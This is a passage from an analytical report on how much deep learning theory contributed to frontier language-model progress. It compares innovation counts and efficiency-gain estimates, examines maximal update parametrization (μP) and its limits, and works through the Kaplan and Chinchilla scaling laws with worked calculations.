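We can also judge theory by what developers adopted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett wanted to know how much compute it takes to develop such innovations, so he had no reason to favour either side of the dispute about theory.

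Eight of the innovations concern architecture, four concern data and how text is split into tokens, and seven make individual operations more efficient. Nine spread training across many chips, six change the training method, and two are scaling laws. Barnett does not record what role theory played, so the classification below is this report's own judgement, and some entries are open to dispute.

| Main source of the innovation | Number | Examples |
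|---|---|---|
| The same calculation, organized more efficiently | 13 | FlashAttention, splitting a model across chips |
| Engineering or intuition, checked by experiment | 18 | Transformer, SwiGLU, low-precision arithmetic |
| A formula fitted to measurements | 2 | Chinchilla and Llama 3 scaling laws |
| A derivation that guided the design | 3 | Rotary position embedding, AdamW |

Barnett marks the 13 innovations in the first row as giving mathematically equivalent results. Their inventors needed computer science but not a theory of how networks learn.

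Two of the three derivations concern rotary position embedding, which gives a Transformer information about word order. Its inventors wanted the attention score between two tokens to depend on the distance between them, not on where they appear in the text. They rotated the vectors used to compute the score, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. If each step adds an angle θ, the rotations at positions 27 and 30 differ by 3θ, and so do those at positions 1,027 and 1,030. Position affects the score only through this difference. A later innovation slowed the rotation so models could handle longer texts.

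The derivation explains why the formula has the desired property, but not why models with this property should learn better. It took experiments to show that they do. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 over the position method in the original Transformer.

AdamW comes closest to deep learning theory because it concerns training itself. Developers often shrink all weights slightly at each training step, and they used to do this by adding a term to the gradient. The popular optimizer Adam divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. A short calculation shows that Adam rescales the added term too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than intended. AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights separately from the gradient update.

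On a strict definition of theory, perhaps one of the 36 qualifies, and none came from a theory of why networks generalize. But the count misses small pieces of theory inside larger inventions. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, divides each attention score by √d, where d is the number of values compared, because a sum of d independent products, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of d. Without this scaling, scores with d = 64 would typically be about 8 in size, and the network would often give nearly all its attention to one token and receive very small gradients. He initialization uses the same kind of reasoning, but the table includes the scaling only as part of the Transformer.

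Initialization is missing from the list, even though every network needs starting weights. Barnett counts the innovations that developers cite, and developers rarely cite what everyone takes for granted.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

A list doesn't show how much more the Transformer contributed than a minor adjustment. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of published language models to estimate that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then tried to reconstruct this figure from individual changes and got about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the last column uses logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain.

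| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From earlier scaling rules to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

The last row covers SwiGLU, rotary embedding, better normalization and learning-rate schedules, and an estimated twofold gain from models that send each token through only some of their weights. The researchers left out better data and tokenizers because the estimates were too uncertain. These omissions may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference from Ho and colleagues' result.

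The researchers obtained the figures by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights, LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and an older style of Transformer without four later improvements. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the avoidable loss for modern Transformers, but only 14% for LSTMs. This gap widens with scale, and the researchers extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The older Transformers improved at almost the same rate as the modern ones.

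Epoch AI's newsletter essay criticized an earlier version of the study for extrapolating its results by five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the Transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the total.

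The twofold gain assumed in the third row may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies of models that use only some of their weights for each token. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

These advances owe little to theory. The Transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the tokens of a text in parallel, and they did not derive its advantage over LSTMs from a theory of learning. Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size against training data came from curves fitted to the results of training runs.

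However, compute-equivalent gain poorly measures progress on the problems where theory has helped most. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes with small efficiency gains make training much more stable. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on models was making larger amounts of compute usable at all. Like He initialization, a method that keeps large runs from failing may show little benefit in tests on small models.

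### Better data and post-training

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to training on more text, and on text much closer to the skills that benchmarks test, such as mathematics and programming. He admits that he presents little detailed evidence, and suggests settling the question by training both old and new designs on both old and new data.

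Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved performance as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

The balance may differ at the frontier. Small models can learn only a limited amount, so they benefit more from carefully selected text. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but helped less as compute grew, until using all the text was better. Patel and Han also did not test text written by AI models or by paid experts, which developers now use heavily.

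Work on data proceeds almost entirely by trial and error. Simon and colleagues name tools for designing datasets as a goal for a mature theory, which suggests that current theory offers little help with this work.

Post-training strengthens the sceptics' case further, and neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues include it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter article, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis is an outsider, but Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably caused the largest recent leap in performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold gain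 in pretraining compute.

Mathematics did play a part in reinforcement learning. A model's reward usually has no gradient, because it comes from an outside check. In 1992, Ronald Williams derived a formula that gets around this by multiplying the reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability. Many current methods build on it. But the formula holds for any system that chooses answers at random from adjustable probabilities, so, like the theorems behind FlashAttention, it does not describe how neural networks learn.

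### When experiments work, and when they mislead

Trial and error works best when trials take little compute, the score is clear and the result carries over to larger models. SwiGLU met all three conditions. Nobody needed to know why it worked, because a few small runs showed a difference well above the noise.

Many innovations took little compute to test. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a tenth of the number used for the experiments in Shazeer's SwiGLU paper. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Engineers can try dozens of ideas in the two years a theorist might need to derive an improvement.

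Growing compute can also make good methods harder to overlook. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. By then, even a badly built version might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so somebody would soon notice. On this view, a theory might have predicted the Transformer's advantage only shortly before someone found it by experiment.

A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in small trials, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss it. Small trials can also suggest a rule that fails later. For example, the scaling rule that developers used before Chinchilla came partly from models that were too small.

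Even a careful comparison may test the wrong settings. Ten hyperparameters with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, too many for any team to try. Experiments have found that, with the right settings, plain gradient descent can train Transformers nearly as well as Adam, although researchers had long believed it was inherently worse. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their LSTMs might also improve with more tuning, which would reduce the Transformer's measured advantage.

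Published improvements often fail in new settings, too. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* found that most of the changes it tested made no meaningful difference. One of them, the Evolved Transformer, was found by automated search. Its final loss was 1.890, slightly worse than the ordinary Transformer's 1.865, although it used about 13% less compute.

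Rahimi and Recht pointed out in 2017 that a better optimizer may do worse on existing networks, because practitioners have spent years adjusting those networks until the usual optimizers could train them. Changing only the network or only the optimizer will not reveal that a different network and a different optimizer would work better together.

Sometimes there is no clear score. Developers hope that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming will make models better at other tasks, but Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure this.

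Experiments are also becoming more expensive. Barnett found that, among innovations that required substantial compute, the compute required grew 2.53-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. The cost of the experiments behind such an innovation has therefore roughly doubled each year. This should make theory more valuable, especially for settings that developers can't afford to test at full size.

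### What the published record leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from companies that publish their methods, but the developers of the most capable models do not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Most multiply effective compute by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calculates that his estimates imply a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Using public sources, the essay estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably contributed less than 10-fold since 2018. It suggests that Amodei may be counting some hardware improvements twice. The companies may also have important methods that outsiders don't know about, and theory may have contributed to some of them.

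Theory that guides a search is hard to trace, even in open reports. Suppose a team uses a derivation to narrow its search from thirty learning rates to three. The final report will give the learning rate, but it may not mention the derivation or the 27 runs it made unnecessary. Citations are also an imperfect guide because, as Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

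Methods that are easy to name also get more space in technical reports. A new layer has a formula and a paper to cite, while months of work on training text may get only a paragraph. Only four of Barnett's 36 innovations concern data and tokenization, although data produced more than three times the gain of model recipes in Patel and Han's experiment. A count of named methods is therefore a poor measure of what drove progress.

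These omissions also hide trial and error, which made up much of the unreported work on data. The record leaves out failed experiments, which makes the search look more efficient than it was, but it also leaves out theories that developers tried and abandoned. Theory could have contributed more than the record shows, but the gaps are not evidence that it did. That evidence would have to come from cases in which a derivation demonstrably changed how developers trained a large model.

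## Maximal update parametrization, a tuning rule derived from theory

The best-known candidate for such a case is maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates as a network's width grows. Developers who follow these rules can tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. Simon and colleagues compare μP with scaling analysis in physics, which lets engineers learn about a full-size ship from a model in a water tank.

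Without such rules, transfer often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over this range, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest. This is a serious problem when the largest model is trained only once.

### Why the learning rate falls as width grows

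If a neuron in a hidden layer of width n has n inputs, each about 1 in size, random starting weights of about 1/√n keep its weighted sum near 1 in size at any width, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

The first training step changes this. The gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by a number that all the neuron's weights share, so the pattern of the update copies the pattern of the inputs. When the network next sees similar text, the n changes all push the sum in the same direction instead of cancelling. Because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η. The neuron's sum therefore changes by about

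n × η

With η = 0.001, the change is about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192. The sum was initially about 1, so the same learning rate makes a moderate correction in the narrow network but overwhelms the original sum in the wide one. The wide network is 32 times as wide, so dividing its learning rate by 32, to about 0.00003, brings the change back to 0.26. Under Adam, the learning rate of a hidden layer should therefore fall as 1/n.

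This argument depends on the updates lining up with later inputs. If the two were unrelated, the changes would partly cancel and their sum would grow only as √n × η. The learning rate would then need to fall by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, instead of 32. The research group EleutherAI and the chip company Cerebras mention this alternative in a footnote to their 2024 practical guide to μP. The alternative later became the main point of disagreement about the method.

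### The rules for each layer

Dividing the learning rate of the whole network by 32 would not work either, because the first layer of a language model would hardly learn. This layer stores a list of n numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It looks up one list at a time and doesn't add anything up across the width, so its changes don't grow as the network gets wider, and nothing would make up for the smaller learning rate.

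The output layer needs a second correction. Gradients reach the hidden neurons through the output weights, so training tends to align each neuron's change with its output weight. With output weights of the usual size, 1/√n, the aligned contributions from n neurons add up to √n. μP starts the output weights at a size of 1/n, which keeps the total at about 1.

The same reasoning applies to attention. The original Transformer divides each attention score by √d, which is the right scaling if the d products summed in the score are independent. During training they become correlated, so the score can grow in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

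For a network trained with Adam whose width grows by a factor m, Yang and colleagues give these rules:

| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate | Example: 0.001 at width 256, moved to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | unchanged | unchanged | 0.001 |
| Hidden layers | divided by √m | divided by m | 0.00003 |
| Output layer | divided by m | divided by m | 0.00003 |

The hidden weights start at the same size as in standard practice, a size that follows from the kind of calculation behind He initialization. The learning rates are new, since developers normally use one rate for all layers.

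These rules keep the updates at a stable size, but that doesn't prove that the best learning rate stays the same. Yang and colleagues point out that the small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, yet narrow enough to perform much worse, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. Their experiments show that such widths exist, but they left the puzzle of why to later work.

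### From signal propagation to Tensor Programs

The earliest work behind μP studied untrained networks. After Glorot, Bengio, He and others had calculated how large starting weights should be, theorists asked how far signals and gradients can travel through very deep random networks. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues published one such analysis, *Deep Information Propagation*, in 2016. Greg Yang wrote two papers with Schoenholz on similar questions over the next two years.

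In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described how very wide networks train, using a function called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the prediction for example x. For the one-weight rent network, K is x × x′. The training step that raised the two-room flat's predicted rent by 3.2 also raised the one-room flat's by 1.6, because K(1, 2) is half of K(2, 2).

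The kernel of a deep network normally changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a certain scaling of the weights, it stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width. This is the exactly solvable limit described earlier, in which the network learns no new features.

Yang's *Tensor Programs* papers, which began in 2019, gave researchers a way to calculate such limits for almost any architecture. The method represents a network and its training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple functions, then tracks how each quantity behaves as the matrices grow. In the fourth paper, posted in 2020, Yang and Edward Hu used it to compare ways of scaling starting weights and learning rates with width. They concluded that only one, μP, lets every layer learn features in the limit while keeping training stable. *Tensor Programs V* extended the rules to Adam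 and tested whether settings transfer.

Simpler arguments might have been enough to derive part of μP. EleutherAI derives the 1/n rule for a hidden layer in a few lines with the law of large numbers. Yang and others published another derivation in 2023, based on how much a matrix can stretch a vector. Microsoft's blog post on the research, *µTransfer*, describes two insights behind μP, and neither requires the full theory. The first is that updates need different scaling from random weights. The second is that a matrix with one fixed dimension, such as the table of embeddings, behaves differently from one that grows in both dimensions.

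The theory mattered more for combining the rules. A wrongly scaled setting distorts the best values of all the others, so an experimenter who corrected only one layer could easily have seen no benefit and given up. The analysis also gave Yang and Hu a reason to look for a different scaling, because it showed that networks could not learn features in the limit most theorists were studying. In the terms used earlier, theory originated μP, since the derivation came in 2020 and the large experiments followed.

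### The GPT-3 experiment

Yang and colleagues worked with OpenAI to test the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They built a small copy with the same number of layers but a width of only 256, which gave it about 40 million weights. They trained the copy 467 times with random combinations of six settings, including the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. The large model used 300 billion tokens, so in terms of weights × tokens the search cost

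40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

or about 7% of the main run, as the paper puts it. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model of the same size trained with GPT-3's original settings. On most tests it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. EleutherAI interprets this as roughly a twofold saving in compute.

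That estimate probably overstates μP's benefit, because the experiment changed several things at once. The μP model used relative attention, which takes into account how far apart two tokens are. The comparison model was supposed to use it too, but the team later found that it had used absolute positions by mistake. Rotary embedding, a different relative method, gave a 1.44-fold gain in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so this mistake alone could explain much of the improvement. The two models also had different learning-rate decay schedules. And the μP model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit, which normally takes more chip time for the same number of operations.

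A smaller experiment in the same paper was better controlled. Yang and colleagues tuned a translation model with 40 million weights using either 5 trials at full size or 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide, which took the same amount of compute. In the median of 25 repetitions, the small trials with μP led to an only slightly better translation score, 35.33 against 35.00 for the full-size trials. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged, so the transfer depended on μP.

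### Evidence of use in frontier models

The strongest evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models trained with variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. Command A is the largest of the four, with 111 billion weights. But none of them was among the most capable models of its time, and μP is not among the 36 innovations that Barnett lists for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

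Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is a stronger example. Meta said it used an internal technique called MetaP to set each layer's learning rate and starting weights, and that these settings transferred across width, depth, batch size and training length. μP has the same goal, and the name suggests a connection. But Meta did not publish the formulas, so MetaP could combine μP with rules Meta fitted to its own experiments.

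The evidence that xAI used μP for its Grok models is indirect. In *u-μP*, Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published Grok code multiplies values inside the network by constants, as implementations of μP often do. Kosson and colleagues also infer the use of μP from the configuration files of Grok-2. Greg Yang and Igor Babuschkin, who co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, were among the founders of xAI, so it would be surprising if the company had not at least tried μP.

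The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker. OpenAI's technical report lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references, but Blake and colleagues point out that the text never cites it. The reference may be left over from a passage that OpenAI removed. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, later the company's chief scientist, so OpenAI knew about the method well before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and had tested it on a model of several billion weights. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4 used μP, a modified version or something else.

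So theory has probably influenced how some frontier models were tuned, though how many is debatable. There is no comparable public evidence on whether Anthropic or Google used μP for their models. We also couldn't infer from adoption alone how much the method helped, since a company may use μP because it is convenient.

### Where the assumptions break down

Developers often found that the original rules did not work on ordinary language models. Blake and colleagues traced the problem to the experiments in *Tensor Programs V*. Many of these used a constant learning rate and passed over the same small text collection many times, which made transfer look better than it was. In a typical training setup for a Llama-style model, the best learning rate changed as the width grew, confirming a result from *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024). Blake and colleagues restored transfer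 by removing the trainable weights from the normalization layers and changing the scaling of weight decay, the slight shrinking of all weights at every step.

Kosson and colleagues propose a reason weight decay matters so much. The 1/n rule assumes that updates line up with the inputs while the existing weights do not. This is true at the start, when the weights are random. After some training, the weights consist mostly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do. The new updates also line up less well than the theory assumes. Each update in these experiments averaged over about a million tokens, far more than the width of the network, and most of those tokens have little to do with the next input. The difference in alignment between updates and weights therefore soon disappears. From then on, a wide network needs updates as large, relative to its weights,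 as a narrow network does, and μP makes them too small.

Weight decay can correct this. If its strength is λ, the usual software shrinks each weight by a fraction η × λ per step. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from gradient steps, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles in proportion to √(η × λ). Suppose the width grows 16-fold, so μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates end up a quarter as large. With independent weight decay, the developer also multiplies λ by 16, which leaves η × λ unchanged, so the relative updates end up as large as in the narrow network.

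In experiments with Llama-style models of up to about a billion weights, Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay. This setting cancels μP's learning-rate reduction for most of the training run, leaving a gentler start that resembles a warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first steps. The researchers could largely reproduce μP's benefit by dropping its learning-rate rule and adding an exponential warmup, though this needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted for half of training.

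These results weaken the explanation of why μP works more than the case for using it. Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent weight decay a valid and practical choice. The derivation correctly describes the first steps of training, which are important for large models. But developers found by experiment that they needed independent weight decay, and an analysis of the first steps alone would have led them to the wrong rule for the rest of the run.

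New architectures cause further problems. Llama 3, Qwen3 and many other models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several attention heads share the same stored values. Developers usually check the scaling rules by training for a few steps and seeing whether values inside the network grow with width. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GQA-μP* that the original rules passed this check, but the best learning rate still changed with the number of heads in a group. They derived a correction that multiplies the learning rate of the shared matrices by (1 + √r)/2, where r is the number of heads that share each one. With four heads per group, the factor is 1.5. Transfer between different group sizes remained noisy, and the researchers advise caution.

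Other extensions cover depth, batch size and low-precision arithmetic, but theory has not always given the right answer. The sixth *Tensor Programs* paper proposed a rule for depth that later researchers' experiments contradicted, and Chickering and colleagues side with the later researchers. In 2022, Microsoft said that μP did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Researchers are also adapting the rules to optimizers such as Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. According to Kosson and colleagues, Muon can keep the alignment of updates low and constant, so it may avoid much of the problem that μP was meant to solve. Developers who change their architecture or optimizer therefore can't rely on the original derivation and have to wait for an extension, derive one themselves or go back to experiments.

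### Other ways to find the learning rate

Developers had discovered part of the rule before anyone derived it. EleutherAI plotted the learning rates of GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LLaMA and another early language model against width, and found that they fell roughly as 1/width. In OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, for example, the smallest model had a width of 768 and a learning rate of 0.0006. The model with 6.7 billion weights was 5.3 times as wide as the smallest, and its learning rate was 5 times lower. The largest was 16 times as wide, but its learning rate was only 10 times lower. The largest models may have strayed from the trend because they were too expensive to tune properly, in which case μP would have helped them most.

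A developer can also fit a formula to experiments. Li and colleagues date the first learning-rate laws based on model size to 2020, the year in which Yang and Hu introduced μP. DeepSeek's report on its first language model, published in 2024, related the best learning rate to training compute, with a reduction of about a quarter for each tenfold increase. Li and colleagues, who work with the Chinese developer StepFun, fitted a more detailed formula called Step Law to the thousands of training runs described earlier. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) gives it as

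best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. When the width grows from 256 to 8,192, the hidden layers contain about 1,000 times as many weights. If the developer also uses 1,000 times as much text, Step Law reduces the learning rate about 17-fold. With the same amount of text, it reduces the rate about 140-fold. Under μP the answer is 32-fold for the hidden layers in both cases, because the derivation doesn't consider the length of training.

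Fitted laws therefore include something important that μP leaves out, but they also have weaknesses. Step Law gives one learning rate for the whole network, and Li and colleagues fitted it with a single learning-rate schedule, so it may not hold for other schedules. Extrapolation can also go wrong, as it did for Yandex's 80-billion-weight model. Still, DeepSeek built competitive models after publishing its own fitted law, which suggests that a developer can do well without μP.

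The most thorough comparison of derived rules is *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), by Everett, Xiao and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained tens of thousands of language models, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion weights, to test μP, standard starting weights and two other schemes, including the one theorists use to study the neural tangent kernel. *Tensor Programs V* had argued that only μP allows transfer across width. Everett and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths under three of the four schemes, as long as each layer had its own suitable scaling rule, and shifted only a little under the fourth.

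Everett and colleagues also found that μP was not the best choice. These are the losses of their largest models with Adam, after tuning the overall learning rate at that size:

| Learning rates | Standard starting weights | μP |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.727 |
| Separate rates that scale with width | 2.576 | 2.646 |
| Separate rates, with constants tuned on a smaller model | 2.572 | 2.599 |

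A different assumption about alignment improved μP slightly, to 2.590, but the standard parametrization still did better. With tuned constants, a standard model with 15.3 billion weights beat the μP model with 26.8 billion. The comparison in *Tensor Programs V* had favoured μP because the μP model had separate learning rates and tuned constants, while the standard model had a single learning rate for all layers.

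The winning models used the same learning-rate rules as μP, constant for embeddings and falling as 1/width for the hidden and output layers. They differed mainly in the output weights, which started at the usual size. Everett and colleagues derived their version by dropping the assumption that changes in the hidden neurons line up with those weights. The alignment they measured during training was mostly moderate and varied a great deal. Their study therefore supports deriving a separate learning rate for each layer, but it is evidence against the claim that μP is uniquely correct. They trained the models without weight decay, so the ranking might change in a more typical setup.

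An older method achieved a similar result without this theory. Adafactor, an optimizer that Noam Shazeer and Mitchell Stern introduced in 2018, multiplies each update by the current size of that layer's weights. Hidden weights are smaller in wider networks, so their updates shrink automatically. When Everett and colleagues added this feature to Adam, a single learning rate for all layers gave a loss of 2.580 with standard weights and 2.574 with μP, close to the best result for ordinary Adam. Google had already used Adafactor to train its T5 model. In Microsoft's post, Colin Raffel, one of T5's creators, said μP provides a theoretical explanation for some of the tricks in that model.

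### What μP saved

The compute used for tuning looks very different depending on the comparison. The table uses the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. The first and last figures for small runs come from simple assumptions about how a team might proceed.

| Method | Additional training runs | Cost relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Five learning rates at full size | 4 full runs | 400% |
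| The developer's own fitted law | 8 learning rates at each of 3 sizes (100 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights), 20 tokens per weight | 9% |
| μP, search in *Tensor Programs V* | 467 runs with 40 million weights | 7% |
| μP, learning rate only | 10 runs with 40 million weights, 16 billion tokens each | 0.3% |
| A published law | none | 0% |

Compared with a fitted law, μP saves at most about 9% of the main run's compute, and a published law that suits the model needs no fitting runs. The percentage shrinks at larger scale because the small runs used for fitting can stay small. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, those runs used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. μP saves an enormous amount of compute compared with a search at full size, but no developer would search that way for a frontier model.

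The remaining benefit is a better final model. A law for a single learning rate cannot set a separate rate for each layer. In experiments by Everett and colleagues, separate rates lowered the loss of a standard model from 2.625 to 2.572, even though the single rate was already well tuned. This is the best evidence that the theory added something beyond convenience, but Adafactor's scaling, available two years before μP, achieved nearly the same improvement.

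We can roughly bound how much time μP saves with the earlier conversion, which assumes 3-fold yearly progress in software and 5-fold growth in compute. If μP doubled training efficiency, as the most favourable reading of the GPT-3 experiment implies, it would save about three months. If it saved only the 9% of compute needed to fit a law, that would amount to about ten days. The true value for a frontier developer is probably closer to ten days in an ordinary year. It would be much higher for a company that avoided a failed run, but no developer has published a case in which μP prevented one.

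## Scaling laws and the division of training budgets

μP helps a developer choose a learning rate once the size of the model is settled. Choosing the size comes first, and mistakes there are more expensive. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more of it. Since about 2020, developers have relied on scaling laws for this choice. These are formulas that relate a model's loss to its number of weights, its training text and its compute.

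Scaling laws are empirical, but they aren't entirely free of theory, because developers use mathematics to turn the fitted curve into advice.

### From a fitted curve to a model size

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at Google's AI company DeepMind. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, it gives the loss as

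L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The team took the formula's shape from theory, using a classical way of splitting up a statistical model's error, and estimated the five constants from experiments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists corrected values from a re-analysis by Epoch AI: E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

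Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the compute, C, is fixed, then D = C / 6N, and the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third, because a larger model leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving for N gives

best N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

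The best amount of text also grows as a power of compute, with the exponent α / (α + β). Because α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half (0.51 for the number of weights and 0.49 for the amount of text). A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore use about 10 times as many weights and 10 times as much text.

The calculus is certain, but the advice is only as good as the fit. The first widely used scaling law gave very different advice.

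### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. For example, doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else limited the model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for a training compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. DeepMind's experiments two years later put both exponents at about 0.5.

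| Increase in compute | Kaplan: weights | Kaplan: text | Chinchilla: weights | Chinchilla: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 832 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, or 1.7 tokens per weight. The ratio was 1.1 for DeepMind's Gopher and only 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion weights.

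Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. In the most direct of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. For every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few weights and the largest were trained on too little text. They then fitted a line through these lowest points to estimate how the best number of weights grows with compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for this growth.

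To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the weights.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a mixed set of difficult tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
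| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its average score beat the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it took about a quarter of the compute to run.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. Chinchilla used the AdamW optimizer instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and a more precise stored copy of the weights. It was also trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so some test questions were more likely to have appeared in its training data. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

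The corrected formula gives an estimate without these complications. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is small, but the formula also implies that a model with 47 billion weights, trained on 890 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher with half its compute. For a model of Gopher's size, the compute-equivalent gain from dividing the budget properly was therefore about 2.

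### How the 2020 error arose

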